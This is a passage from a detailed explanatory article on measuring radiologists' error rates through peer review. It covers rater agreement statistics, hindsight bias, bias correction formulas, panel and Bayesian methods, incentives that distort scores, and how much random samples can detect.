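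Kappa values from different studies are therefore hard to compare, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) also warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. They suggest reporting at least two measures of agreement. The value of 0.20 describes how consistently specialists grade something that a colleague has already called a discrepancy, not agreement across a department's whole output. Those grades can send a radiologist's report to a committee.

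Kappa also depends on the question. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) had eight neuroradiologists in Montreal report 119 scans twice within two days. The second radiologist never saw the first report and could not tell which scans were part of the study. Kappa was 0.86, usually considered excellent, for whether a scan showed any clinically relevant finding. But in 15.1% of cases, one radiologist left out a relevant finding or the two contradicted each other about whether a lesion had changed. Two radiologists who both report a brain tumour count as agreeing that the scan is abnormal, even if one calls the tumour stable and the other thinks it is growing.

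### Judging an old scan beside the new one

Radiologist B scores the March scan with the November one open, knowing where the nodule is and that it later grew. This saves time but makes hindsight bias more likely.

Harvey (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients With Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, examined earlier mammograms from 73 patients whose cancers were too small to feel. Reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of the patients when they didn't know the outcome, and in 75% when they could compare the earlier mammograms with the later one that showed the cancer.

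Most of the additional signs were asymmetric densities, areas where one breast looks denser than the other. These are also common in healthy breasts. Harvey concludes that failing to report them was not necessarily an error.

A second study helps to separate the effect of knowing the diagnosis from the effect of seeing the later scan. Saaremaa (2001) had radiologists read the earlier mammograms of 320 women, knowing throughout that every woman had later developed cancer. They could see the tumour in 14% of cases without the later mammogram and in 29% with it. Looking a second time may have helped, but the later mammogram also showed them where to look. Hiding the diagnosis from reviewers would therefore do little good if they could still see the later scan.

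Some tumours that reviewers see only in hindsight are real misses, but others are too vague for anyone to recognise until they grow. Brady cites a 1983 study of lung cancers found by X-ray screening, in which 90% were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, one of them taken 53 months before. If visibility in retrospect were enough to make an error, 90% of the cancers the programme found would count as errors.

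The Royal College of Radiologists uses a stricter test, which counts a missed finding as an error only if most radiologists should have seen it without hindsight. Reviewer B can't judge this reliably with both scans open. A fairer test would be to mix the March scan with ordinary scans, show them to several radiologists and count how many report the nodule. That takes several readings per case, so a department could do this only for serious disputes.

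Hindsight makes reviewers record more errors, so it can't explain why routine peer review records so few.

### From the reported rate to the true rate

The reported rate depends on reviewers' specificity as well as their sensitivity, because they also flag some sound reports:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 1% of a department's reports contain an error, and its reviewers have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. Among 10,000 reports, 100 contain errors, and reviewers flag 60 of them. They also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,900 sound reports, or 99. That makes 159 flags, a reported error rate of 1.59%. Even with 99% specificity, about 62% of the flags are false, because sound reports far outnumber faulty ones.

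A department that knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0159 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0059 ÷ 0.59, or 1%. The next table keeps the reported rate at 1.59% and shows how the result changes if the department has misjudged how accurate its reviewers are.

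| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 99% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 99.5% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 98.5% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 98% | −0.7% |

A ten-point mistake about sensitivity barely changes the corrected error rate. A half-point mistake about specificity can nearly double that rate or reduce it almost to zero, and a full-point mistake can make it negative, which is impossible. Specificity matters this much whenever errors are rare, because false flags then make up much of the reported rate.

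The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, meaning that reviewers flag sound reports almost as often as faulty ones. The formula then divides by a number close to zero. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99%, the divisor is 0.19, so any chance error in the reported rate becomes about five times larger.

Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 reports that the department knows to be sound. If it planted 50 such reports and reviewers flagged two, it would know only that specificity was between about 86% and 99%. That is enough to spot very careless flagging, but far too imprecise for the correction.

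Even without planted cases, a very low reported error rate shows that reviewers rarely flag sound reports. In the second Alberta study, reviewers gave scores of 3 or 4 to 0.42% of reports. If all those scores were mistaken, the reviewers' specificity would still have been above 99.5%. The rate doesn't establish their sensitivity, but if 3% of the reports contained a significant error, reviewers caught at most 14% of them.

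### Asking a panel

A department can also try to make its reviews more reliable by having several reviewers judge each case. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this on 1,100 chest X-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Most of the researchers worked at Google Health, and they wanted dependable answers for testing AI tools. Two separate panels of three radiologists looked for six findings on each image. The researchers measured agreement between the panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when there is no reliability and 1 when agreement is perfect.

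| Finding | One radiologist from each panel | Majority vote | Present if any panel member saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

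Majority votes were more consistent than individual opinions for every finding. For fractures, though, it worked better to accept the finding if even one panel member reported it. When radiologists disagreed about a fracture, those who hadn't reported it had usually overlooked it, and they tended to accept it once a colleague pointed it out. A majority vote would have discarded a fracture that only the most observant member had noticed.

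Disagreements about fluid in the lungs were mostly about how much was enough to report. Discussion helped, and the panel decided in most of these disputed cases that the finding was absent. Nodules remained difficult under every method, partly because one panel was more inclined to record a possible nodule as uncertain, which the analysis counted as present.

Panel members held the discussions online without knowing one another's identities, which made it harder for a senior colleague to dominate. They settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds, but a panel could need nine readings of one image, three at the start and three in each round. The study measured only whether the two panels agreed, so a nodule that all six radiologists missed would have counted as perfect agreement.

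These results suggest that peer review should handle different kinds of disagreement differently. If reviewers disagree about whether a finding is there at all, one reviewer's flag should be enough to make the others look again. If they all see the finding but disagree about whether most radiologists would have reported it, a vote or a discussion makes more sense.

### Estimating reviewers' mistakes without known answers

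Äijö and colleagues propose a cheaper way to use panels. Their method, the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate (BIRAR), sends only a small sample of scans to several reviewers and uses the results to interpret ordinary single reviews. It applies to findings that radiologists can grade, such as whether a knee ligament is normal, partly torn or completely torn (grades 0, 1 and 2). It has four steps:

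1. Three reviewers independently grade the same random sample of scans. In the simulation, the sample was 300.
2. A statistical model compares their grades with the original radiologists' grades. From the pattern of agreement, it estimates how common each true grade is and how often original radiologists and reviewers mistake one grade for another.
3. For every combination of original grade and reviewer's grade, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each true grade.
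4. A single reviewer grades each remaining scan. The method replaces each verdict of "agree" or "disagree" with the probability that the original grade was wrong, then averages those probabilities to get a radiologist's error rate.

The second step needs no biopsy or other reference standard. If three independent reviewers grade a ligament as normal and the original radiologist graded it as torn, the original radiologist most likely made a mistake, because three reviewers are less likely to have all made the same one. Over hundreds of scans, such patterns show how often each group is wrong.

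For the third step, the authors give an example in which half of all scans are truly grade 0, 30% are grade 1 and 20% are grade 2. The original radiologist chose grade 0 and the reviewer chose grade 1. To weigh each possible truth, multiply how common it is by the chance that the original radiologist would choose 0 and the chance that the reviewer would choose 1:

| True grade | How common | Original chooses 0 | Reviewer chooses 1 | Product | Probability |
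|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0319 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.0420 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 5% |

The final column divides each product by the sum of all three. There is a 41% chance that the original radiologist was right, so BIRAR counts this disagreement as 0.59 of an error, whereas ordinary peer review would count it as one full error. When both radiologists choose grade 0, there is still a 3% chance that both are wrong, and BIRAR counts that too.

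Äijö and colleagues compared BIRAR with single reviewers and majority panels in their simulation, where the true error rate was 17%.

| Method | Total reviews | Median difference from the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per scan | 9,000 | +9.41 points |
| Majority of three, same number of scans | 27,000 | +3.15 points |
| BIRAR | 9,000 | −0.62 points |

Majority panels still overstated the rate because two of the three reviewers were sometimes both wrong, and their mistake was counted as the original radiologist's error. In a scenario where every reviewer was worse than the radiologists under review, the single reviewer's overstatement grew to 15.09 points, while BIRAR's estimate was 1.22 points too high.

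These results depend on favourable assumptions. The simulated reviewers graded each scan without being influenced by the original report, and on scans with the same true grade, their mistakes were unrelated to the original radiologist's. Real radiologists tend to miss the same faint findings, and the model cannot detect a nodule that all of them overlook. Abnormal scans were also far more common in the simulation than in most screening work. The authors say that real data informed the error rates, but in their supplement they also call the rates "effectively arbitrary choices".

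The simulation also gave all 100 radiologists the same true error rate, so it did not test whether BIRAR can distinguish good radiologists from bad ones. It may not do this well, because it uses the group's average pattern of mistakes to interpret everyone's disagreements. In a simplified version with two equally common grades and 17% error rates for both the group and the reviewers, a radiologist with a true error rate of 5% would get an estimate of about 13%, and one with a true rate of 40% would get about 24%. The estimates rank the two correctly, but the second radiologist's estimated rate is less than twice the first's, while the true rate is eight times as high.

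BIRAR is therefore more convincing as a way to estimate a department's overall rate. To use it, a department would need a separate calculation for each type of finding, a fairly stable group of reviewers, and reports structured enough to extract the grades. The paper reports a simulation but no test on real peer reviews. Äijö, Elgort and five co-authors reported that they were employed by Covera Health, a radiology quality company, and held equity or stock in it. Äijö and Elgort also have a patent pending with the company.

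### Why errors by reviewers can push the rate either way

In the simulation, a single reviewer overstated the error rate by more than half. In real departments, routine peer review appears to find only a fraction of the significant discrepancies that independent readers find. The formula can produce both results because reviewers behave differently in the two settings. The sensitivities and specificities below are illustrative.

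| Type of review | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent re-grading of difficult scans | 17% | 83% | 83% | 28% |
| Independent reading of ordinary CT scans | 3% | 70% | 98.5% | 3.6% |
| Routine scoring by a colleague who has read the report | 3% | 15% | 99.9% | 0.5% |

Someone who re-grades a difficult scan from scratch makes new mistakes. Even the same radiologist may reach a different conclusion the second time, as the radiologists in Abujudeh's study did in about a third of their own cases. Each of these differences looks like an error by the first reader.

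A colleague who starts with the finished report is less likely to raise false alarms, because the report's interpretation is usually reasonable. But reading it first can also discourage a full search of the images. Guérin and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between their results and those of routine peer review. They also suspect that reviewers in an audit, out of charity, record only the most serious discrepancies they notice.

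In a meta-analysis of CT studies by Wu and colleagues, the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second radiologist could see the first report and 12.1% when it was hidden. The 12.1% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 29.4%), and the two groups of studies covered different scans. Hiding the report probably led reviewers both to catch more real errors and to raise more false alarms, so 12.1% is not necessarily closer to the true rate than 2.0%.

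Missed errors and false alarms cancel out in the measured error rate when they are equal in number. If 1% of reports contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of those, this happens when reviewers wrongly flag about 0.4% of sound reports (a specificity of about 99.6%). Reviewers who wrongly flag a larger share will overstate the error rate, even though they miss 40% of errors.

Checking only the flagged reports upsets this balance because it removes false flags but doesn't find missed errors. In the earlier example, a perfect committee would throw out the 99 false flags and confirm the 60 real ones, so the reported rate would drop from 1.59% to 0.6%, when the true rate is 1%. To find the other 40 errors, the committee would have to examine the reports that reviewers had passed, where only about one in 246 contains an error. The committee in the first Alberta study and the second experts in Moscow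 both checked only flagged reports.

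## How incentives and working relationships shape the scores

A reviewer who notices an error and says nothing lowers the reported error rate as much as one who never notices it. Surveys and software records show that radiologists may withhold criticism, avoid awkward cases or leave assigned reviews undone. They may also respond to criticism of their own work by criticising other people's, which would push the rate up. Some of this is deliberate, but much of it happens because radiologists are busy and see little point in the reviews.

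In 2012 the ACR surveyed 16,000 of its members. According to Torres and colleagues, only 186 of 1,405 respondents (13.2%) did peer review for any reason other than a hospital or accreditation requirement. Only 19.8% said that peer review had changed how they practised. Fewer than one in ten of the members surveyed answered, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. In a separate survey at one academic institution, 44% called peer review a waste of time.

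### Seeing an error and not recording it

About a third of respondents to the 2012 survey said radiologists at their practice under-reported disagreements. In a later ACR poll of more than 300 practices that used RADPEER, 31% thought their practice under-reported significant discrepancies and 44% did not, according to Radiology Business. These are impressions of what colleagues do, so they can't show how many discrepancies go unrecorded.

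In the later survey, about 56% of radiologists feared that lawyers could obtain the reviews for a malpractice case, and 38% worried about the programme's effect on their hospital credentials. Just over half disliked being graded by their peers, and 35% felt awkward judging senior colleagues.

At Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto, 36 of the 39 staff radiologists answered an anonymous questionnaire shortly before a formal review programme began. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, 58% doubted that they could be unbiased about a close colleague's report. Among the more experienced radiologists, 94% said they would tell a colleague about an error, compared with 68% of those with less than ten years in the job. *Peer Review in Radiology* (Grenville, Doucette-Preville and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of Canadian residents and fellows in which 80% were comfortable telling one another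 about errors, but only 21% were comfortable telling staff radiologists.

Questionnaire answers may not match behaviour, but there is some evidence from actual reviews. At the children's hospital whose rates Swanson published in 2012, some reviewers made minor criticisms of a report in the comments and still gave it a 1. O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that their own reviewers did the same, because scores of 2 were much rarer than in other programmes. Reviewers in both places seem to have left mainly small disagreements out of their scores, which would lower the overall discrepancy rate more than the rate of significant discrepancies.

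Besides a shortage of time, working relationships probably affect the scores. In *5 ways to create a culture of safety in radiology*, Argy draws on his evaluations of dozens of practices to describe a tendency to play down or ignore a colleague's oversights. He found this tendency less obvious when radiologists were reading scans from outside institutions. This is one consultant's observation, but a shortage of time alone would not explain why radiologists are more forgiving of people they work with.

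A reviewer who gives a 1 to a report they believe is wrong is deliberately falsifying the data, though they usually gain nothing except an easier working life.

### Which cases radiologists choose

Critics of peer review often assume that radiologists pick easy cases, and Jennifer Broder saw this at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts. Software there offered each radiologist two random cases a day and let them skip either one. She told Orenstein (2019), in *Peerless Review*, that many people skipped a case if it was too hard, or if it contained a mistake and they felt uncomfortable reviewing it. Of the scores they gave, 99% were 1s. Broder had also found mistakes in her own reports that nobody had pointed out, according to RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018).

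The largest comparison of selection methods found a bias in the opposite direction. McEnery, Riley and Steele's *Comparison of Error Detection Rates in Mandatory vs. Voluntary Professional Peer Review* analysed 124,114 reviews from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, recorded while its radiologists interpreted 1.01 million studies between November 2010 and March 2013. Radiologists could voluntarily review any earlier scan they were using for comparison. The software also assigned each radiologist compulsory reviews equal to 5% of the cases they read, and interrupted anyone who tried to finish a dictation without completing one.

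| Score given | Voluntary reviews (77,723) | Compulsory reviews (46,391) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,009 (1.30%) | 351 (0.76%) |
| 3 or 4 | 834 (1.07%) | 164 (0.35%) |
| Any discrepancy | 1,843 (2.37%) | 515 (1.11%) |

Discrepancies were about twice as common in the voluntary reviews, and scores of 3 or 4 were three times as common. McEnery and colleagues think radiologists will interrupt their work to report an error but won't bother to report that they agree with a colleague. The voluntary rate is therefore higher than the rate across all the hospital's work.

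Reviews started differently at the two hospitals. At Lahey, the software presented a case and the radiologist could decline it, so uncomfortable cases went unreviewed. At MD Anderson, the radiologist had to start a voluntary review, and finding an error was a better reason to do so than agreeing with the original reading. If this explanation is right, a department can't assume that letting radiologists choose which cases to review makes its reported error rate too low.

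McEnery and colleagues consider the 1.11% rate from compulsory review more accurate. It comes from a better sample, but it may still be too low. Reviewers had to agree or disagree before they could finish the report they were working on, and agreeing took one click while disagreeing meant typing a reason.

It's normal for a radiologist short of time to skip a long case at the end of a shift, but in the database this looks the same as deliberately skipping a case because it contains a colleague's mistake. Volunteering errors helps the department find problems and isn't gaming, but it distorts the error rate if the department mixes those cases with the random sample. Hershey Medical Center keeps them apart by sending errors that staff find elsewhere through a different internal review, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

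### Reviews that nobody finishes

In the first Alberta study, the ten radiologists skipped 24% of their assigned reviews, although all of them had volunteered. Individual rates ranged from 0% to 74%. The radiologist with the highest rate skipped 213 of 288 reviews and accounted for 40% of all skipped reviews.

Some of these reviews were impossible because the software selected old cases whose images or reports weren't in the current system. Early in the pilot, it also selected joint injections, which involve no diagnosis to check. Other reviews were inconvenient because a radiologist who put one off for long enough had to log in to a separate program and search for the images by hand. O'Keeffe and colleagues did not record why each review was skipped. But two radiologists finished all 387 of theirs, so technical faults probably don't account for most of the difference between individuals.

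Participation can also decline over time. Torres and colleagues cite a programme with more than 42,000 reviewed reports in which use fell by 56% between the first and last quarters of a 42-month study. Only 0.5% of its reviews found a potentially meaningful discrepancy, so most radiologists would have seen few useful findings from their effort. In the ACR's later survey, 53% gave lack of time as the reason their practice did not use RADPEER routinely, and 18% said it had not significantly improved quality.

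Unfinished reviews distort the discrepancy rate only if the skipped cases differ from the completed ones. If the skipped cases in Alberta had contained discrepancies at five times the recorded rate of 0.7%, the rate for all assigned cases would have been about 1.4%. When the practice made review compulsory, completion rose to 92.8% of 31,293 assigned cases, which should have revealed many of those discrepancies. But O'Keeffe and colleagues found almost the same discrepancy rate as before. Either the skipped cases were much like the others, or radiologists finished the extra reviews without looking carefully.

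### Paying for the number of reviews

Many departments set review quotas, and some attach money to them. Robert Pyatt of the RADPEER committee told Diagnostic Imaging that at some practices, radiologists who don't do the minimum lose 10% of their bonus. At Hershey, radiologists who meet the quota receive a few hundred dollars twice a year. Pyatt also saw nothing wrong with doing 20 reviews every Friday, as long as the selection was random.

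Every review counts the same toward a quota, but disagreeing takes longer. In the Bern study, reviews that ended in a score of 3 took more than two and a half times as long as those that ended in agreement. A reviewer who disagrees may also have to write an explanation and deal with an unhappy colleague. A reviewer who is behind on a quota therefore has a reason to agree quickly.

*Peer-to-Peer* (Flanders, Gorniak and colleagues, 2013) describes how radiologists at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia responded when reviewing became very easy. Before 2010, they had to enter each case's details on a separate website, and in 2009 only 44% took part. The department then added a review button to the software they used for viewing scans. It hid the original radiologist's name and set "agree" as the default answer. Participation reached 100% in 2011, and reviewers chose the default 98% of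 the time.

That percentage is similar to what other departments report, so it doesn't prove that anyone was clicking without looking. But the records don't show whether a reviewer who agreed had looked carefully. Over 30 months, 55 radiologists submitted 26,468 reviews, but individual totals ranged from 1 to 2,613. The busiest reviewer did about a tenth of them, so that person's strictness or leniency would have had a large effect on the department's rate.

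The clearest example of gaming among these behaviours is clicking "agree" on an unread case to protect a bonus, but no study has measured how often this happens.

### Does criticism provoke criticism?

Radiologists at Johns Hopkins Hospital tested whether people who receive a discrepancy, known informally as a "ding", become more likely to give one. They examined reviews by 13 neuroradiologists from January 2016 through January 2018.

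The hospital's software randomly selected reports from the previous 24 hours and showed them to a reviewer without the author's name. The reviewer could agree, record a missed finding or record a misinterpretation, and had to say whether a miss was clinically significant. The original radiologist immediately received an email about any discrepancy, which did not name the reviewer. Each month, neuroradiologists had to review at least 3 cases for every 100 they read, so someone who read 600 had to review 18. Meeting this quota counted towards an annual bonus.

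The researchers divided each month into two blocks of about 15 days. Reviewers submitted 486 discrepancies, 161 of them in a block in which they had also received one. That share can't show an effect by itself, because it depends on how many blocks included a received discrepancy. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that allowed for some radiologists being more critical than others. Each discrepancy a radiologist received was associated with submitting 14% more discrepancies in the same block (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%). The effect in the next block was not significant (9% fewer, with an interval from 17% fewer to 2% more).

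The effect is small in absolute terms. According to the model, a radiologist who received no discrepancies submitted an average of 0.47 per block. A 14% increase adds about 0.07, so it would take around 15 received discrepancies to produce one extra submission. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out the harshest reviewer, who submitted more than four times the average number.

They leaned towards retaliation as the explanation, but accepted that criticism might also make reviewers more careful. They argued that a radiologist might be grateful to learn of a serious miss but annoyed by a trivial one, and the association was statistically significant only for discrepancies that were not clinically significant. But their estimates give no reason to think that radiologists reacted more strongly to trivial criticism. The increase was about 14% after a trivial discrepancy and about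 30% after a serious one. The second estimate was not statistically significant because it was much less precise, with an interval from 4% fewer to 73% more.

It would also have been difficult to retaliate against a particular colleague. Reviewers did not know who had criticised them or whose report they were reading, although they could identify the report's author by looking up the case in another system. Without doing that, an angry radiologist could only have retaliated against the group as a whole.

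Greater diligence would produce the same numbers, because a radiologist who has just learned of a missed aneurysm may search the next scan more carefully and find more real errors. *Radiologist Opinions of a Quality Assurance Program* offers slight support for this. In that survey of a teleradiology company, which reads scans remotely, radiologists who took preventive action after an error tended to think better of the quality programme. Somebody would have to check whether the extra discrepancies were correct to tell diligence from spite. At Johns Hopkins, the division chief examined a discrepancy only if the original radiologist challenged it.

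The data did not record the order of events within a block, so there may have been no reaction at all. A radiologist who criticised a report and later received criticism counted the same as one who received criticism first. If there was a reaction, it must have faded within a few days, because submissions did not increase in the next block. Radiologists who received a discrepancy on the 14th would often have responded after the 15th, in the next block. A reaction spread evenly over a week should have raised submissions in that block by roughly 4%, which is outside the interval.

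Workload could explain the pattern more simply. Suppose a radiologist reads 400 scans in the first half of March and 100 in the second, and reviews colleagues' reports at the required 3%. The radiologist will do 12 reviews in the first half and 3 in the second. Colleagues will also have about four times as many of this radiologist's reports to review in the first half. The discrepancies the radiologist gives and receives will both cluster in the first half, even if nobody is reacting to the discrepancies they receive. The software counted the scans each radiologist read and the reviews each completed, but the published model adjusted for neither.

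Torres and colleagues cite the study as evidence of another bias in peer review. The study is good evidence that the discrepancies radiologists gave and received rose together, but weak evidence that they retaliated. Retaliation, if it happened, would be the most clearly deliberate misuse of scoring.

### Which remedies address which problem

Having software select the cases prevents radiologists from choosing their own, but only if they can't quietly decline the ones they are given. A department should let reviewers skip a case that can't be assessed, require a reason, and count each person's skips, so it can see whether someone is skipping mostly long cases or mostly those by a particular colleague. MD Anderson goes further by interrupting the radiologist's dictation. O'Keeffe and colleagues report that radiologists have generally resisted systems that stop them from working until they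 finish a review.

At Sunnybrook, 92% of radiologists wanted anonymous review. The programme there hid the reviewer's name from the author but showed the author's name to the reviewer, which protects reviewers from reprisals but doesn't prevent favouritism. Hiding the author's name deals with favouritism, and may have contributed to the fivefold rise that Yacoub and colleagues found at Loyola. Johns Hopkins hid both names. In a survey reported by Radiology Business, 38% of radiologists thought anonymity would improve the reporting of disagreements, while 30% thought the opposite. In a small department, reviewers may recognise a colleague's writing style even when the name is hidden.

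At the children's hospital, completion of peer reviews rose from 42% to 76% over a year after the department began sending radiologists monthly figures on their own reviewing. There was no comparison group, but the improvement is large for a cheap measure that doesn't reduce anyone's pay. The monthly figures help with reviews that radiologists forget or treat as a low priority. They won't make anyone more candid, and a radiologist can raise their completion rate by agreeing with every report they review.

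The Johns Hopkins researchers suggested a cooling-off period in which radiologists couldn't submit reviews for seven days after receiving a discrepancy. This would help if they were retaliating, but if criticism made them more careful, it would exclude them when they were reviewing best. If workload explains the pattern, it would only delay reviews. To find out, a department could randomly choose which notices to send immediately and which to send a week later, then have someone who doesn't know which were delayed check the discrepancies the recipients then report. It should delay only notices that don't affect a patient's care.

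Keeping scores out of pay and discipline addresses the strongest motive for withholding criticism, and follows from the argument for separating coaching from judging. But radiologists have to believe that the scores won't be used that way. According to Broder, Lahey didn't use its scores for anything, yet people who received a score other than 1 worried about who would see it. Reported discrepancies there rose from 64 in the ten months before the department dropped scoring to 488 in the ten months after. The department had also begun asking radiologists to report errors instead of giving them random cases to review, so the increase can't be attributed to dropping scores alone.

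Radiologists can distrust a review programme even when it gives no scores. In *Peer Learning Program Metrics*, Kadom, Reddy and colleagues (2022) followed five paediatric neuroradiologists in Atlanta through the first year of a peer learning programme. Each was supposed to submit five cases a month, but they never all did so in the same month. Two said they had avoided submitting cases because they did not fully trust that the programme was separate from performance assessment. A representative of the committee that investigates doctors' performance had been attending the meetings. Kadom and colleagues stopped inviting that person, made the discussions fully anonymous and began each meeting with a reminder that state law protected them.

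A department can make similar promises about pay and promotion, but it has less control over how courts use peer review data. In the ACR's 2012 survey, the most common concern was that the data could be used in legal proceedings, which 65.4% of those who answered raised. Changing the bonus scheme would not remove that fear, so a department also needs legal advice on what its state's law protects before it tells radiologists that their reviews are confidential.

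## What a random sample can detect and what targeted selection adds

A department can learn only a limited amount from a random sample, even if radiologists finish every assigned review and score it candidly, because significant errors are rare and each radiologist receives few reviews. Suppose colleagues check 300 of radiologist A's reports and find no errors. Radiologist A may be an excellent reader, or an ordinary one whose errors happened to fall outside the sample.

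### Zero errors in 300 reviews

If A's true error rate is p, the chance that 300 randomly chosen reports are all sound is (1 − p)^300. This is 22% if p is 0.5%, 4.9% if p is 1% and 0.2% if p is 2%. Statisticians usually reject a rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the upper 95% confidence limit on A's error rate is just under 1%.

The rule of three gives the same answer without a calculator. After n reviews with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In the first Alberta study, 385 mammogram reviews without a discrepancy are compatible with a rate of up to 0.8%. The external panel described by Merritt and Baram-Clothier read 200 to 300 reports per radiologist, so a radiologist with no errors in the sample could still have had an error rate as high as 1.5% with 200 reports,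 or 1% with 300.

The limit on what a random sample can detect depends on the number of reports colleagues check, and hardly at all on their share of the total. Three hundred reports drawn from 10,000 are almost as informative as 300 drawn from 3,000. *Redefining the Practice of Peer Review Through Intelligent Automation Part 2* (2017) warns that the usual 5% random selection may badly underestimate a practice's error rate. A small random sample makes the estimate less precise, but not too low on average. The underestimate comes from reviewers who miss errors or don't record them.

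The rule of three also gives a weaker bound with those reviewers, because it limits only the rate of errors they would record. If they record a fifth of the real errors, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

### Telling a poor reader from an ordinary one

A hospital that renews privileges wants to know whether a radiologist is worse than the rest. Suppose ordinary radiologists make significant errors in 1% of reports and A makes them in 2%. The department accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary radiologist (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of flagging A (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of reviews is:

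n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the ordinary rate and p₁ is A's rate. The two terms in the numerator are 0.164 and 0.118. Their sum divided by 0.01 is 28.15, and the square of that is about 790.

If reviewers record only a fifth of errors, the department is comparing recorded error rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, and the same formula gives about 4,000. One radiologist's rate is still twice the other's, but there are far fewer recorded errors from which to detect the difference.

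| A's true rate, against an ordinary 1% | Reviews needed if reviewers record every error | Years at 200 reviews a year | Reviews needed if they record a fifth | Years at 200 reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 790 | 4 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 3% | 240 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 6 |
| 5% | 75 | 0.4 | 390 | 2 |

These figures are approximate, and exact methods would give numbers up to 50% higher in the bottom row. The figures also assume that reviewers raise no false alarms.

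Two hundred reviews a year is realistic. At Thomas Jefferson University, 55 radiologists did 26,468 reviews over 30 months, or about 190 a year each. Orenstein describes two random cases a day at Lahey, which would come to about 440 a year if nobody skipped any. Accreditation rules also call for separate statistics by type of scan, which would divide the 200 reviews among X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound.

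A year of scores can identify a radiologist who makes several times as many errors as everyone else, provided the reviewers are observant, but not one who makes twice as many. A department of ten radiologists with 200 reviews each has 2,000 reviews, which is enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate within the year if reviewers record most errors.

### Outliers among equals

Now suppose a hospital group has 100 radiologists who are all equally good, with a true error rate of 1%. Each receives 300 reviews, and reviewers record every error. Chance alone would produce roughly this league table:

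| Errors found in 300 reviews | Apparent rate | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.3–0.7% | 37 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.0–1.7% | 50 |
| 6 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 7 or more | 2.3% or higher | 3 |

Eight of the 100 radiologists appear to have at least twice the true error rate, and five appear to make no errors. A department that investigates anyone with seven or more errors would investigate about three radiologists a year who are no worse than their colleagues. Over ten years, it would investigate about 28 of the 100 at least once.

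The same threshold misses most of the radiologists it is meant to catch. A radiologist whose true error rate is 2% has only a 39% chance of reaching seven errors in 300 reviews. If five of the 100 radiologists had that rate, the department would expect to flag two of them, along with three ordinary colleagues. Requiring a high count two years in a row would remove nearly all the false outliers, but it would also miss most of the real ones.

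A high count is therefore a reason to review more of someone's work, ideally with their name hidden, but a poor basis for deciding their privileges.

### Two studies that favour targeted selection

Random sampling also finds few errors for the effort, which two widely cited studies have quantified. In targeted selection, a department reviews cases where something suggests an error.

Jason Itri of the University of Virginia and colleagues compared a year of each method in an abdominal imaging department with ten radiologists. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* gives the results of their 2018 study:

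| | Random review, modelled on RADPEER | Cases that radiologists submitted because they contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | nearly 1,700 | 190 |
| Minor discrepancy | 44 | 60 |
| Significant | 0 | 94 |
| Major | 0 | 36 |

None of the random cases had a significant or major discrepancy, while 130 of the 190 submitted cases did (68%).

The reviewers recorded no significant discrepancies in 1,700 reports, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on the department's recorded rate at about 0.18%. Independent readers usually find significant discrepancies in 2% to 4% of reports on this kind of work, which would be 34 to 68 cases. The reviewers were probably letting nearly everything pass, because the 130 serious errors from the other scheme make it hard to believe that these ten radiologists were extraordinarily good. The sample may also not have been very random, since radiologists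 doing random reviews often skip complex CT and MRI scans because they take longer, according to Radiology Business.

The second study comes from a 776-bed academic hospital that performs more than 620,000 examinations a year. *Improving Radiology Peer Learning* (Trinh, Boland and Khorasani, 2019) compared six months of scored reviews with six months of a new messaging tool that ran alongside them. Radiologists could use the tool to tell a colleague what had happened to a patient whose earlier report they had just reread, praise a good call, or ask for a second opinion.

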